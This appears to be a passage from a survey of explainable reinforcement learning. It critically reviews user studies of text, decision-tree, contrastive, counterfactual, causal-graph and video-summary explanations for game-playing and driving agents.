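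People predicted significantly better with the language model's path-based text than with no explanation, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The odds of a correct answer were 4 times as high according to the paper's main text and 14 times as high according to its appendix. For someone who is right half the time without help, that would mean 80 or 93 per cent accuracy. People always made the unaided prediction first, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

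The main text and appendix are also inconsistent about trees. The language model's text beat the template in both versions, by odds of 18 in the main text and 4 in the appendix. But people who read the bare path did much worse than people with no explanation according to the main text's figures, and better according to the appendix's. The rewriting evidently helped, but it is unclear whether the path was useful without it.

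Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' accuracy between the language model's text and the expert's (p = 0.455), but the test had too few cases to show that the two were equally good. It used only the 16 cases in which a person was right with one text and wrong with the other, and the p-value implies that these split 10 to 6. A significant result would have required a split of at least 13 to 3. Participants clearly preferred the expert's explanations.

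Participants did not reliably prefer the explanations that helped them predict the agent's behavior. They liked the text based on earlier moves about as much as the path-based text, although their predictions were far worse with it. In interviews, some said they knew such an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of a different agent.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false statements and bad reasoning in the explanations. They found no significant link between the errors participants marked and the actual errors, and concluded that people cannot reliably detect statements a language model has made up. The data are too imprecise to establish this. The estimated odds ratio was 1.6, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 10, so the data are also compatible with people being fairly good at detecting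 errors. Giving the model a faithful path to prevent false statements is still safer than relying on readers to catch them.

### Readers who differ from the group

In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), 17 people directed a simulated self-driving car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a saliency map. After the first practice task, 30 per cent of the recommendations were wrong. Participants knew that wrong advice would come with an irrelevant reason, such as the time of day or the radio station. The researchers scripted all the explanations, so none came from a trained agent.

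On average, people ranked text first, saliency maps second and trees last, and every difference was significant. They also followed wrong advice less often with text than with saliency maps (p < 0.01), but the paper reports no significant difference here between text and trees. The task suited text particularly well, because an irrelevant reason is easy to notice in a sentence like "We should turn left because it's near noon."

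Many people did not fit this pattern. A fifth of participants preferred trees to saliency maps, and five of the 17 made the fewest mistakes with a format other than text. Some did worst with the format they liked best. Tambwekar and colleagues argue that systems should therefore adapt explanations to each person, based on performance as well as preference. But each person completed only three of the main tasks with each format, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

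### Trees with nameless features

A decision tree or written explanation can only be as meaningful as the features it uses. The Ms. Pac-Man tree in *ReShap* split on numbers such as "feature 12", which came from a neural network and had no stated meaning. Qian and Zhao tested a similar tree on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning.

In both studies, participants could see the tree while they worked out which action it gave in four cases, so their accuracy measures how well they read the tree rather than what they learned from it. The studies also measured response time and trust in the tree. Neither study included another format or a control group, so they cannot show whether a tree is better than text.

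Putting such a tree into words does not explain what its features mean. *ReShap* uses a language model to write explanations of its trees, but a sentence about feature 12 is no more informative than the threshold itself, and a more vivid sentence would rely on a guess about what the feature means. Zhang and colleagues' method also needs features that people can name, and does not work directly on images. In the spacecraft-landing game, the features are quantities such as speed and angle, so readers would understand a tree or a sentence about them.

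### When text beats a tree

Readers preferred text in the city, but they made better predictions with the tree on the highway. This may be because the explanations had to cover different amounts. In the city, one sentence gave the reason for one turn, and readers only had to judge whether it was relevant. On the highway, the text described a whole policy, and readers had to find the part that applied to the car's current situation. A tree suits that kind of search, at least when it has only seven questions.

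None of these experiments varied the size of the tree, so they don't show at what size its advantage disappears. Text is easier to adapt to a harder task because a writer or program can leave things out. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also applied their method, with 15 influence predictors, to the survival game Crafter, where the program mentions only the strongest influences on each route. They checked by computer that the predictors closely matched the agent's values, but this does not show that people would understand the shorter account. Readers also can't tell what it omits, whereas a complete tree gives an action for every state.

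The best format also depends on why the reader wants the explanation. A passenger asking why the car changed lanes needs one reason, and the highway results suggest that simplified wording helps people with little computing experience. A developer looking for a fault needs to check the exact conditions, including those that did not apply in that case. A program could suit both readers by giving a written sentence first and showing the decision-tree path on request, but none of these studies tested that combination.

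## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A text or tree that describes a whole policy grows as the task gets harder. Contrastive and counterfactual explanations may stay short, because they describe only a difference between two actions, two agents or two situations.

### Another outcome or another cause

When a Ms. Pac-Man agent turns right at a junction, a contrastive explanation might be "Turning left would have led into a ghost." A counterfactual one might be "Without the ghost, the agent would have turned left."

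A contrastive explanation names an alternative outcome (here, another action the agent could have taken), while a counterfactual explanation names an alternative cause. The distinction comes from Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things to each other.

Researchers often confuse the terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual", as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out. That paper, which is not about reinforcement learning, adds that the distinction blurs when there are only two options. For example, if Ms. Pac-Man can only go left or right, anything that stops her from going right also makes her go left. With five actions, removing a ghost might make her go up instead, which would not answer someone who asked why she didn't go left.

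A method's name does not reliably indicate which kind of explanation it gives. Amitai and colleagues call their driving clips "counterfactual", but the clips show what would happen if the agent took a different action, so they are contrastive in Miller's sense.

### The argument for contrasts

The case for contrastive explanations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People explain an event by comparing it with something else that they expected.
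2. A comparison needs fewer causes than a complete explanation.
3. An explanation with fewer causes is easier to use.
4. Contrastive explanations should therefore help people understand agents.

The first premise has the most support. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, describes it as perhaps the most important finding of his review of more than 250 papers. One of his examples is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist probably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. The two questions have different expected alternatives, and the alternative a questioner has in mind also reveals what they do not understand.

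Miller illustrates the second premise with a program that labels a picture as a crow. A complete explanation would list the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks why it is not a magpie already knows that it is a bird, and only needs to know the differences, such as the magpie's white colouring. How much shorter this explanation is depends on how similar the alternatives are, since a crow and an emu differ in far more ways.

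Philosophers have disagreed about whether contrastive questions require less explanation. According to Miller, Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", so a full answer has to explain both parts. Lipton replied that people want to know less than this. A full answer about a barn fire would have to mention the oxygen in the air and explain why other barns do not burn down, but most people only want to hear about the dropped cigarette.

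The third premise, that contrasts are less demanding, has the weakest support. Miller cites three philosophers for it, but they were writing about explanation in general, so the claim needs testing on people who are trying to understand an agent.

### Contrastive trees in a maze

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested contrastive explanations with decision trees in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*. Participants predicted the next move of a player called Bob in a 20-by-20 maze. For the contrastive questions, they first memorised the rule of another player, Alice, who moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if the way is blocked.

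A complete tree showed Bob's action at every end point. A contrastive tree showed his action only where it differed from Alice's, and showed "same as Alice" everywhere else. Small trees had three levels of questions and four or five end points, and large trees had five levels and nine or ten end points. The researchers randomly generated policies for Bob and selected some for each combination of sizes. Every participant answered one question with each kind of tree in each combination.

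The analysis excluded the 36 of 87 participants who failed the practice questions, so the results apply mainly to people who are comfortable reading trees. Because participants could see the tree while they answered, the study tested how well they could read it rather than what they had learned from it.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Which was faster? | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
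|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | no significant difference (t = −1.99) | 86% | 80% |
| small | large | complete (t = −3.03) | 83% | 72% |
| large | small | no significant difference (t = 0.41) | 84% | 92% |
| large | large | complete (t = −4.33) | 90% | 80% |

The t value measures how large a difference is relative to its uncertainty, and a negative value means people were faster with the complete tree. People were never significantly faster with contrastive trees, even when those trees had only about half as many end points. They also found small complete trees significantly easier than contrastive trees of either size.

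Large contrastive trees took significantly longer to use than small ones (t = −4.75). For complete trees, the effect of size was not significant after correcting for multiple tests (t = −1.99).

Accuracy did not differ significantly in any combination, but this is weak evidence that the formats were equally good, because the published test results imply that at most 11 people in each combination were right with one tree and wrong with the other. When the contrastive tree was smaller, eight people were right with only one of the trees, and six of them were right with the contrastive tree. Much shorter contrastive trees may therefore improve accuracy, even though they did not save time.

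### Which premise fails

These results count most clearly against the third premise. A contrastive tree can be short because it relies on a rule the reader has to remember. A reader who reaches "same as Alice" must recall Alice's rule and apply it to the current square. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that remembering the rule adds to mental load, but they did not measure this directly.

An appendix lists a test of "contrast reference" that found no significant effect (p = 0.60). The test probably compares questions that needed Alice's rule with questions that the tree answered directly. If so, looking up Alice's move may not be what slowed people down. They may instead have lost time because a tree with two kinds of answer is harder to read, or because they were holding the rule in mind throughout.

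The second premise is true only for some pairs of policies. If Bob copies Alice except that he goes left near the right-hand wall, the contrastive tree needs one question and the complete tree needs several. But if Bob always tries to go up, the complete tree needs no questions, while the contrastive tree has to separate the squares where Alice also goes up from those where she does not.

The study did not test the first premise, because participants had only just learned Alice's rule and had no reason to expect Bob to follow it. They also had to predict Bob's moves rather than make sense of a surprising one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* argues that the alternative should represent the person's own reasoning, but in this study it was Alice's rule.

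Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to do better with larger policies, because complete trees would become very hard to understand. This is most plausible when a new agent differs from a familiar one in only a few situations, for example after a small update. A complete tree might then have hundreds of end points, while the contrastive tree has only five. But people would need to know the familiar agent well, and its policy would be much harder to remember than Alice's.

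### Causal answers in StarCraft II

An explanation can also contrast single actions, which is closer to the questions people ask when an agent surprises them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built a program that answers "why?" and "why not?" questions about an agent in a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent had four actions, and nine variables described the state.

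The researchers first drew a graph by hand to show which variables affect which others, and through which actions. The program then learned an equation for each effect while the agent trained. For example, when the agent trains marines, the size of its army depends on its supply depots and barracks:

$$A_n=F_{A_n,A_m}(S,B)$$

Here *A*<sub>n</sub> is the number of army units, *A*<sub>m</sub> the action of training marines, *S* the number of supply depots and *B* the number of barracks. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward and reports only the first and last steps.

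For a "why not?" question, the program also works out a state in which the other action would have been the right choice. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and builds another, but with three depots it would have built barracks. The printed answer is only that the agent prefers to build a supply depot in order to have more of them, and that its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. It leaves out both depot counts, so a reader doesn't learn what would change the agent's decision.

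The researchers divided 120 people evenly into four groups. Participants watched five short clips, and those in the groups with explanations could ask questions about them. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| causal | 10.90 |
| causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
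| names a variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| none | 8.53 |

People with the simpler causal explanations predicted significantly better than people with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with the named variable (p = 0.034). If "I don't know" counts as wrong, they answered about 1.2 more questions out of eight correctly than the group with no explanation. The clips were new, and half of them required people to combine causes from different explanations, so the test measured learning. The extra detail brought no benefit, and the group that received it did not do significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.097).

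The causal explanations improved participants' predictions, and participants rated them as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the named variable. But the explanations did not significantly improve self-reported understanding of the agent or change trust in it. Because participants could ask both "why?" and "why not?", the results do not separate the effect of the contrastive explanations from that of the others.

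### Adding the action that comes next

Madumal and colleagues extended the method in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They first collected 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour from 30 people and found that many mentioned a later action that the current one makes possible. For example, the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. The new explanations therefore name this later action.

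They also take the agent's reasons from a decision tree fitted to its policy. The older equations describe how the game works, so they explain why an action would be good, which may not be why the agent chose it.

Each of 90 participants did three tasks and received a different type of explanation in each.

| Share of correct answers | No explanation | Causal | Causal with later action |
|---|---|---|---|
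| fighting an enemy | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| rescuing a missing unit | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| building together with the agent | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The original causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting task (p = 0.019). That test counted each person's four answers separately. A test on each person's score fell just short of significance (p = 0.056), so these results only partly support the main result of the first study.

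The new explanations were better than no explanation in all three tasks, but better than the original ones only in the building task. In that task, people had to choose their own next action in a project that required a series of structures, and an explanation of what each step makes possible is especially useful for that choice. The new explanations also differed from the original ones in two ways, so the later action may not be the only cause of the improvement.

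### Causal graphs for expert players

Drawing a causal graph by hand becomes impractical in larger games. *CausalXRL* learns the arrows from recordings of the agent's play, although experts still choose the variables. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid, each variable is the number of units of one type, such as blue barracks. For each pair of variables, the program estimates the effect of one on the other:

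$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x\right]$$

*Y*(1) is the change in the second variable when the first is high, *Y*(0) is the change when the first is low, and *X* is all the other variables, which stay the same. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of its estimates have the same sign.

In a version of MicroRTS with 14 variables, the graphs predicted the agent's actions correctly 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a decision tree. In a balancing task with four variables, the tree was correct 94 per cent of the time and the graphs 91 per cent. Graphs may therefore be more faithful than trees when there are many variables, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

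Eight experienced strategy-game players answered prediction questions with and without a graph. They got all eight answers right with it and four of eight without it. If each player answered one question each way, a paired test gives a p-value of 0.125, so the result only weakly suggests that the graphs improve prediction. One question was which of the player's own unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. The graph's arrows show the answer directly, so this question tested whether players could read the graph.

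The players gave the graphs high ratings but did not rate the alternative, so the study cannot show that the graphs improved satisfaction. The players were less satisfied with the amount of information in the graph of the agent's overall strategy (3.75 out of 5) than in the graphs of single situations (4.38).

One player was confused by two arrows showing that heavy and ranged units each reduced the other. Once the experimenter explained them, the player understood that the agent was trading one type off against the other. Both arrows disappear from the graph of the overall strategy under a stricter threshold, so they were among the least certain.

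### Clips of the action not taken

The contrastive clips of Amitai and colleagues show people the consequences of another action instead of describing them. To make a clip, their program returns a simulated car to an earlier moment, forces it to take its second-best action, and then lets the agent drive as usual for a few steps. A red rectangle shows where the car would have gone. The program selects the moments at which the two futures differ most in value:

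$$\text{importance}(s_i)=\left|V(s^{p}_{i+k})-V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

*V* is the total future reward the agent expects from a state, *p* marks the path it took, *q* marks the alternative, and *k* is the number of steps (seven in the study). If the agent's path leads to a state worth 20 and the alternative leads to one worth 14, the moment's importance is 6.

A single forced action often makes little difference, because the car can return to its lane. When the researchers selected moments by the gap between the actions' Q-values, the paths with and without the forced action were almost identical. They also tried moments from the agent's typical driving. On the less informative of these, people shown only clips or only reward bars did worse than a coin toss, and only the combination of the two still helped.

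In the main experiments, people understood the agent's preferences best when they saw the clips with reward bars. People who saw only the clips scored somewhat higher than those who saw a plain summary, but Amitai and colleagues do not report whether that difference was significant. The explanations did not significantly change people's satisfaction or their confidence in their answers.

### Altered screens in Pac-Man

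Huber and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations in Miller's sense. They sorted game screens by the action the agent takes and trained a network to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another, much as similar networks turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. During training, the network had to produce realistic screens that belonged to the new group. It also had to turn them back into the originals, which discourages unnecessary changes.

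The altered screens often failed to change the agent's decision. Three Pac-Man agents took the intended action on only 59, 49 and 46 per cent of them, compared with 28, 20 and 20 per cent for an older method. A label above each screen named the action the agent would supposedly take, so many of these explanations were probably false.

One agent had learned to pursue blue ghosts, another to eat power pills and a third to stay alive. Participants saw five screens from each agent and picked the object most important to its behavior. Those who saw only the original screens identified the right object for an average of 0.80 of the three agents. The average was 1.18 with the older method's altered screens and 1.65 with the new method's. The new method's result was significantly better than both alternatives (p = 0.001 and p = 0.038).

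Altered screens improved people's understanding of what the agents prioritized. The older method's screens also seemed to help, even though they rarely changed the agent's action. People may have learned mainly from which objects changed and which stayed the same, in which case the screens worked more like saliency maps than counterfactual explanations.

Part of the gain may also come from how participants were excluded. Each group began with 30 people, and the researchers excluded anyone who never looked at the altered screens. This rule could not apply to the control group. They kept all 30 people in the control group but only 23 in the group with the altered screens, and those 23 may have been more attentive on average.

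Better understanding did not help participants choose the right agent for earning points or surviving. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowing the game well. An aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

The new screens did not improve satisfaction either. A test of whether people were more satisfied with them than with no explanation gave a p-value of 0.996, which implies that people were less satisfied. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the altered screens.

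### What a coffee-making agent expected to see

People might find altered screens more useful when an agent has failed and they need to know what went wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a modified version of the survival game Crafter. The agent had to make coffee from unusual ingredients such as lava, so that people could not rely on common sense.

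The agent had a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The researchers trained a second network on the same recordings in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state. When a user wants the agent to take a different action, the first network predicts the state that action would have led to, and the second generates a picture of the state that should have come before that predicted state. The picture is meant to show a world in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted.

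In four scenarios, the researchers secretly removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent failed to make the coffee properly. All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then chose an object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
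|---|---|---|
| removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| all scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. People who saw the pictures were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and reported a lower workload, and they took no longer to answer. Of the experiments with contrastive or counterfactual explanations described here, this one had by far the most favourable results.

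However, the task suited the explanation unusually well. The researchers deliberately trained each agent in a single, unchanging world so that it would fail when something was different. The generated pictures therefore resembled that original world, and participants could find the answer by comparing them with the snapshots. A photograph of the kitchen before the change might have worked just as well without revealing anything about the agent. Participants could diagnose these failures, but the study did not test whether they could predict the agent's actions or name its preferences.

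Singh and colleagues hope such pictures will let people control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, since most users cannot retrain it. To do this reliably, people would need to know how much to change. A picture without the ghost shows that its absence matters, but not whether moving it three squares away would be enough.

Explanations that give a range could fill this gap. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of a program that works with tables of data, found that ranges significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation, but single altered cases did not. For Ms. Pac-Man, a range might be "the agent turns left whenever the ghost is more than six squares away".

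Ranges would be harder to produce for agents whose decisions depend on many factors. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. In a more complex environment, many changes could reverse the same decision, and a designer would have to choose which to show.

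## Video summaries, demonstrations and diagrams of behaviour

A video shows what an agent did, whereas altered screens show how it might act in situations that never happened. An agent can meet far more situations than anyone has time to watch, so a person or a program has to choose which to show.

### Choosing the moments that matter

Ms. Pac-Man and four ghosts can occupy a maze of 150 squares in about 76 billion ways, even before counting which pills are left. A few complete games show only a tiny fraction of these arrangements, and much of the play is uneventful. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour, during which a viewer could easily stop paying attention.

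Their program, HIGHLIGHTS, makes a short video of the moments when the agent's choice matters most, much as sports scouts compile clips of a player. It calculates the importance of a state as the highest Q-value minus the lowest:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The difference is large when a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's future reward. The table applies the formula to three states with invented Q-values. The last column shows a variant that later researchers used.

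| Situation | Left | Right | Up | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor of pills, no ghost nearby | 12 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| ghost on the left, two safe exits | −6 | 9 | 8.5 | 15 | 0.5 |
| power pill on the left, ghosts closing in | 30 | 8 | 4 | 26 | 22 |

If the video has room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS shows the power pill and the ghost and leaves out the corridor.

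The program builds the summary while the agent plays. Once the summary is full, each new state replaces the least important one in it if the new state scores higher. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program processed 50 games and kept five 40-step clips, each including the steps just before and after the important moment.

Because all five clips might show the same kind of escape, a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares a new state only with the most similar state in the summary. Suppose the summary contains an escape with an importance of 15 and a cherry with an importance of 9, and a new escape has an importance of 20. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would replace the older escape, whereas the original version would replace the cherry because it has the lowest importance. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, for example in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises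 policies in text.

### What the importance score misses

The score is higher for dramatic moments than for ordinary behaviour. An agent may spend most of a game in corridors like the one in the table, but a viewer who sees only its narrow escapes could conclude that it constantly takes risks.

The program also relies on the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong. If a poorly trained agent has not learned that ghosts are dangerous, its Q-value for turning left towards the ghost might be 9 instead of −6. The importance of that state then falls from 15 to 0.5, and the summary leaves out the mistake that kills the agent. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states that people consider important.

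Choosing moments by their Q-values can show viewers uninformative ones, even when the Q-values are correct. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the importance formula to a small version of Pac-Man. When the agent's task was to eat, the most important states were those right next to food, because eating it is much better than moving away. Nobody would expect the agent to need guidance there.

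The number of actions also matters, because one terrible action is enough to make a state seem important, even if the agent would never consider it. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, used a version of Pac-Man with nine actions. Some of the actions overlap, such as "left" and "up-left", and the agents had hardly tried others, so the lowest Q-value could be meaningless. The researchers therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value, rather than the lowest, from the highest. This measure can give a dangerous state a low score. In the table's ghost example, turning left would be fatal, but the state scores only 0.5 because the agent has two good ways to escape.

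Separate summaries can also make agents hard to compare. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), two agents of very different ability may act alike in their most important states, so their summaries look the same. If the summaries show different situations, viewers cannot tell what either agent would have done in the other's situation. The paper proposes showing situations in which the agents disagree.

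### Picking the better player

Despite these weaknesses, HIGHLIGHTS helped people judge how good an agent was. Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Forty participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for choosing the better agent.

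The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips of the agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips were particularly misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and many participants took this as a sign that it would soon die.

In a second experiment, with 48 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which produces more varied summaries. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. People who made this comparison often mentioned a clip in which the weakest agent was eaten, so part of the benefit came from seeing a failure.

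Whether showing important moments helps may depend on the task, since Septon and colleagues found a benefit in Ms. Pac-Man but not in their highway game.

### Better clips or better annotations

Huber and colleagues tested whether the choice of moments in a video summary matters more than showing what the agent attends to. They trained one Pac-Man agent with the ordinary rewards, one with rewards only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Their 133 participants saw either important moments, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, or typical moments, drawn at random from the agent's play. Half of each group also saw saliency maps as green highlighting on the video. Each summary covered only about 1 per cent of the 10,000 recorded steps.

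Participants selected up to three objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for good choices and losing points for bad ones. They also described each agent's strategy and chose the better player from each pair of agents.

| Video | Average score for choosing objects | Better player chosen |
|---|---|---|
| typical moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| typical moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
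| important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| important moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people important moments significantly improved their choice of objects, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). It also helped them choose the better player, but this improvement was significant only without maps (p = 0.014).

These clips probably worked well because they reveal an agent's goal. If an agent earns rewards only from power pills, its Q-values should differ most when one is near, so its most important moments will tend to show power pills. People who saw these moments named the agents' specific goals more often.

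Saliency maps did not significantly improve either result. Among people who saw typical moments, those with maps were worse at choosing objects. The published test was one-sided, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, so the maps may have misled people.

The results were slightly better for the maps when participants described the agents' strategies in writing. When participants saw important moments, their average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088). The maps helped people notice that the agents mainly attended to the area around Pac-Man, but fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers mentioned the highlighting.

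An agent that had not yet learned which information was important spread its attention across the screen. Some people in the pilot studies thought this agent was good because it seemed to consider more information.

### Showing strengths and weaknesses

People improving an agent need to know where it fails as well as how good it is overall. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) tested this with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping on logs. The study analysed answers from 77 of the 82 participants recruited.

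The three trained agents differed in ability. The best agent reached level 4.6 on average. A far-sighted agent detected cars from so far away that it became too cautious and often ran out of moves, reaching level 2 on average. The third received such a large penalty for drowning that it never entered the river and never got past level 1.

Sequeira and Gervasio compared 11 ways of choosing clips. Some showed only favourable or only adverse situations, according to the agent's own value estimates. Others showed situations that were common or rare, or in which the agent's choice of action was consistent or varied. Several mixed these kinds of situation, and one used a single longer clip that followed the agent from an adverse situation to a favourable one. Each participant saw six of the 11 methods, with all three agents side by side, and thought the agents were human players.

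In one question, the researchers asked where each player needed more practice. They compared the answers with where the agent had lost its lives, using a measure from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible mismatch).

| Clips | Best agent | Far-sighted agent | Agent that avoids water |
|---|---|---|---|
| favourable situations | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| adverse situations | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
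| favourable and adverse | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| common and rare | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| one clip of each of six types | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| one longer clip | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

People who saw favourable situations had a poor idea of where the far-sighted agent needed practice, and those who saw adverse ones underrated the best agent. Combining common and rare situations worked best overall. This suggests that HIGHLIGHTS summaries would benefit from including some ordinary behaviour.

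More variety did not always help. People who watched summaries with one clip of each type did poorly on several questions, and Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the mixture confused them. Half of the clips in these summaries showed rare situations or ones in which the agent was uncertain, which may also have made the agents seem less capable.

The results for the agent that avoids water are hard to interpret because the study defined the correct answer by where the agent lost lives. This is a poor measure of weakness when an agent avoids the part of the task it cannot do. This agent most needed to learn to jump onto logs, but it never entered the river and so lost no lives there. Participants who correctly said that it needed practice on the river were therefore counted as wrong.

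### Asking for clips

In all these studies, a program or a researcher decided what people would see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets people search for the behaviour that interests them. Users choose conditions from menus for how a clip starts, how it ends and what happens in between, and the system finds matching clips in a library of recorded play.

For a simulated highway, a user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. After watching them, the user could also require the car to stay behind another vehicle throughout. The highway menus allow 30,000 different queries, and those for Frogger allow almost 11 billion.

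The system translates each query into a logical formula about a sequence of events. For example, a query for clips in which the frog starts on the road, moves down at some point and ends by drowning could become:

$$\text{road}\wedge F(\text{down})\wedge F(\text{last}\wedge\text{drowned})$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", *F* means "now or later", and "last" is true only in the final frame. Users see only the menus, so they do not need to know any logic.

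Searching for clips of specific behaviour can help people find what triggers a fault. One Frogger agent sometimes moved down for no apparent reason. A user could search for clips in which it moves down although the road ahead is clear, then for clips in which it never moves down. If a car is on the left in every clip from the first search and in none from the second, the car is a likely trigger. A HIGHLIGHTS summary might not show any downward moves, since a pointless step back may reduce the agent's reward only slightly.

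Amitai and colleagues tested ASQ-IT in two user studies. In one, people without expert knowledge could understand and write queries. In the other, participants with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in agents and did better with ASQ-IT than with a static summary. They were also more engaged, and used the clips to test and reject their own ideas about the agent.

The study of faults does not show that people without such knowledge could also find them. A domain expert also chooses the conditions on the menus, so users cannot search for a trigger that the expert did not think of. The system searches recorded play, so a fault that never occurred in the recordings will not appear.

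### Demonstrations as lessons

People need some idea of what to look for before they can search. A program can instead teach them by showing demonstrations in a planned order and testing them along the way. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) builds on such a method by Lee, Admoni and Simmons.

The method assumes that people watch what a robot does and work out which rewards would make that behaviour sensible. Each demonstration narrows the possibilities:

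$$w^{\top}(\mu^{*}-\mu)\ge 0$$

Here *w* is the list of reward weights, μ\* is the list of feature counts along the robot's route, and μ is the same list for an alternative route. The inequality means the robot's route must earn at least as much reward as the alternative.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and an extra *m* points for each muddy square. If the robot takes eight steps around the mud instead of six steps through one muddy square, then 8 ≤ 6 + *m*, so *m* is at least 2. If it later takes six steps through one muddy square instead of ten steps around, then 6 + *m* ≤ 10, so *m* is at most 4. After these two demonstrations, an attentive viewer knows that the mud penalty is between 2 and 4 points.

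The program orders such lessons from easy to hard. For example, it might teach the trade-off between distance and mud before adding recharging stations. It also estimates what people are likely to believe at each stage and chooses demonstrations that contradict common mistakes. According to Narayan, Lee and colleagues found that this ordering and feedback on test answers each helped people predict the robot's actions. But there seemed to be a limit to how well people understood subtle policies, whatever help they received.

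In the thesis, Narayan tested whether studying mistakes would help people learn about robots. In school mathematics, students who explain and correct wrong solutions often remember the material better. The 39 participants learned about a taxi robot on a grid of 12 squares and a robot that could fetch a skateboard on a grid of 30 squares. All saw the same demonstrations, but their practice questions differed. One group predicted the robot's route, another also explained their predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. Most of the wrong routes were common answers in earlier studies.

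The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they predicted correctly, either immediately (p = 0.528) or a day or so later (p = 0.873). Between the two tests, the groups that wrote explanations or corrected errors improved slightly, while the group that only made predictions got worse. Narayan takes this as a sign of better memory, but these changes did not differ significantly between groups either (p = 0.590).

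The apparent trend may also reflect who returned for the later test. Twelve of the 14 people who only made predictions came back, compared with eight of the 13 who also explained their predictions. Narayan estimates that a larger study would need at least 20 people in each group, and perhaps 40.

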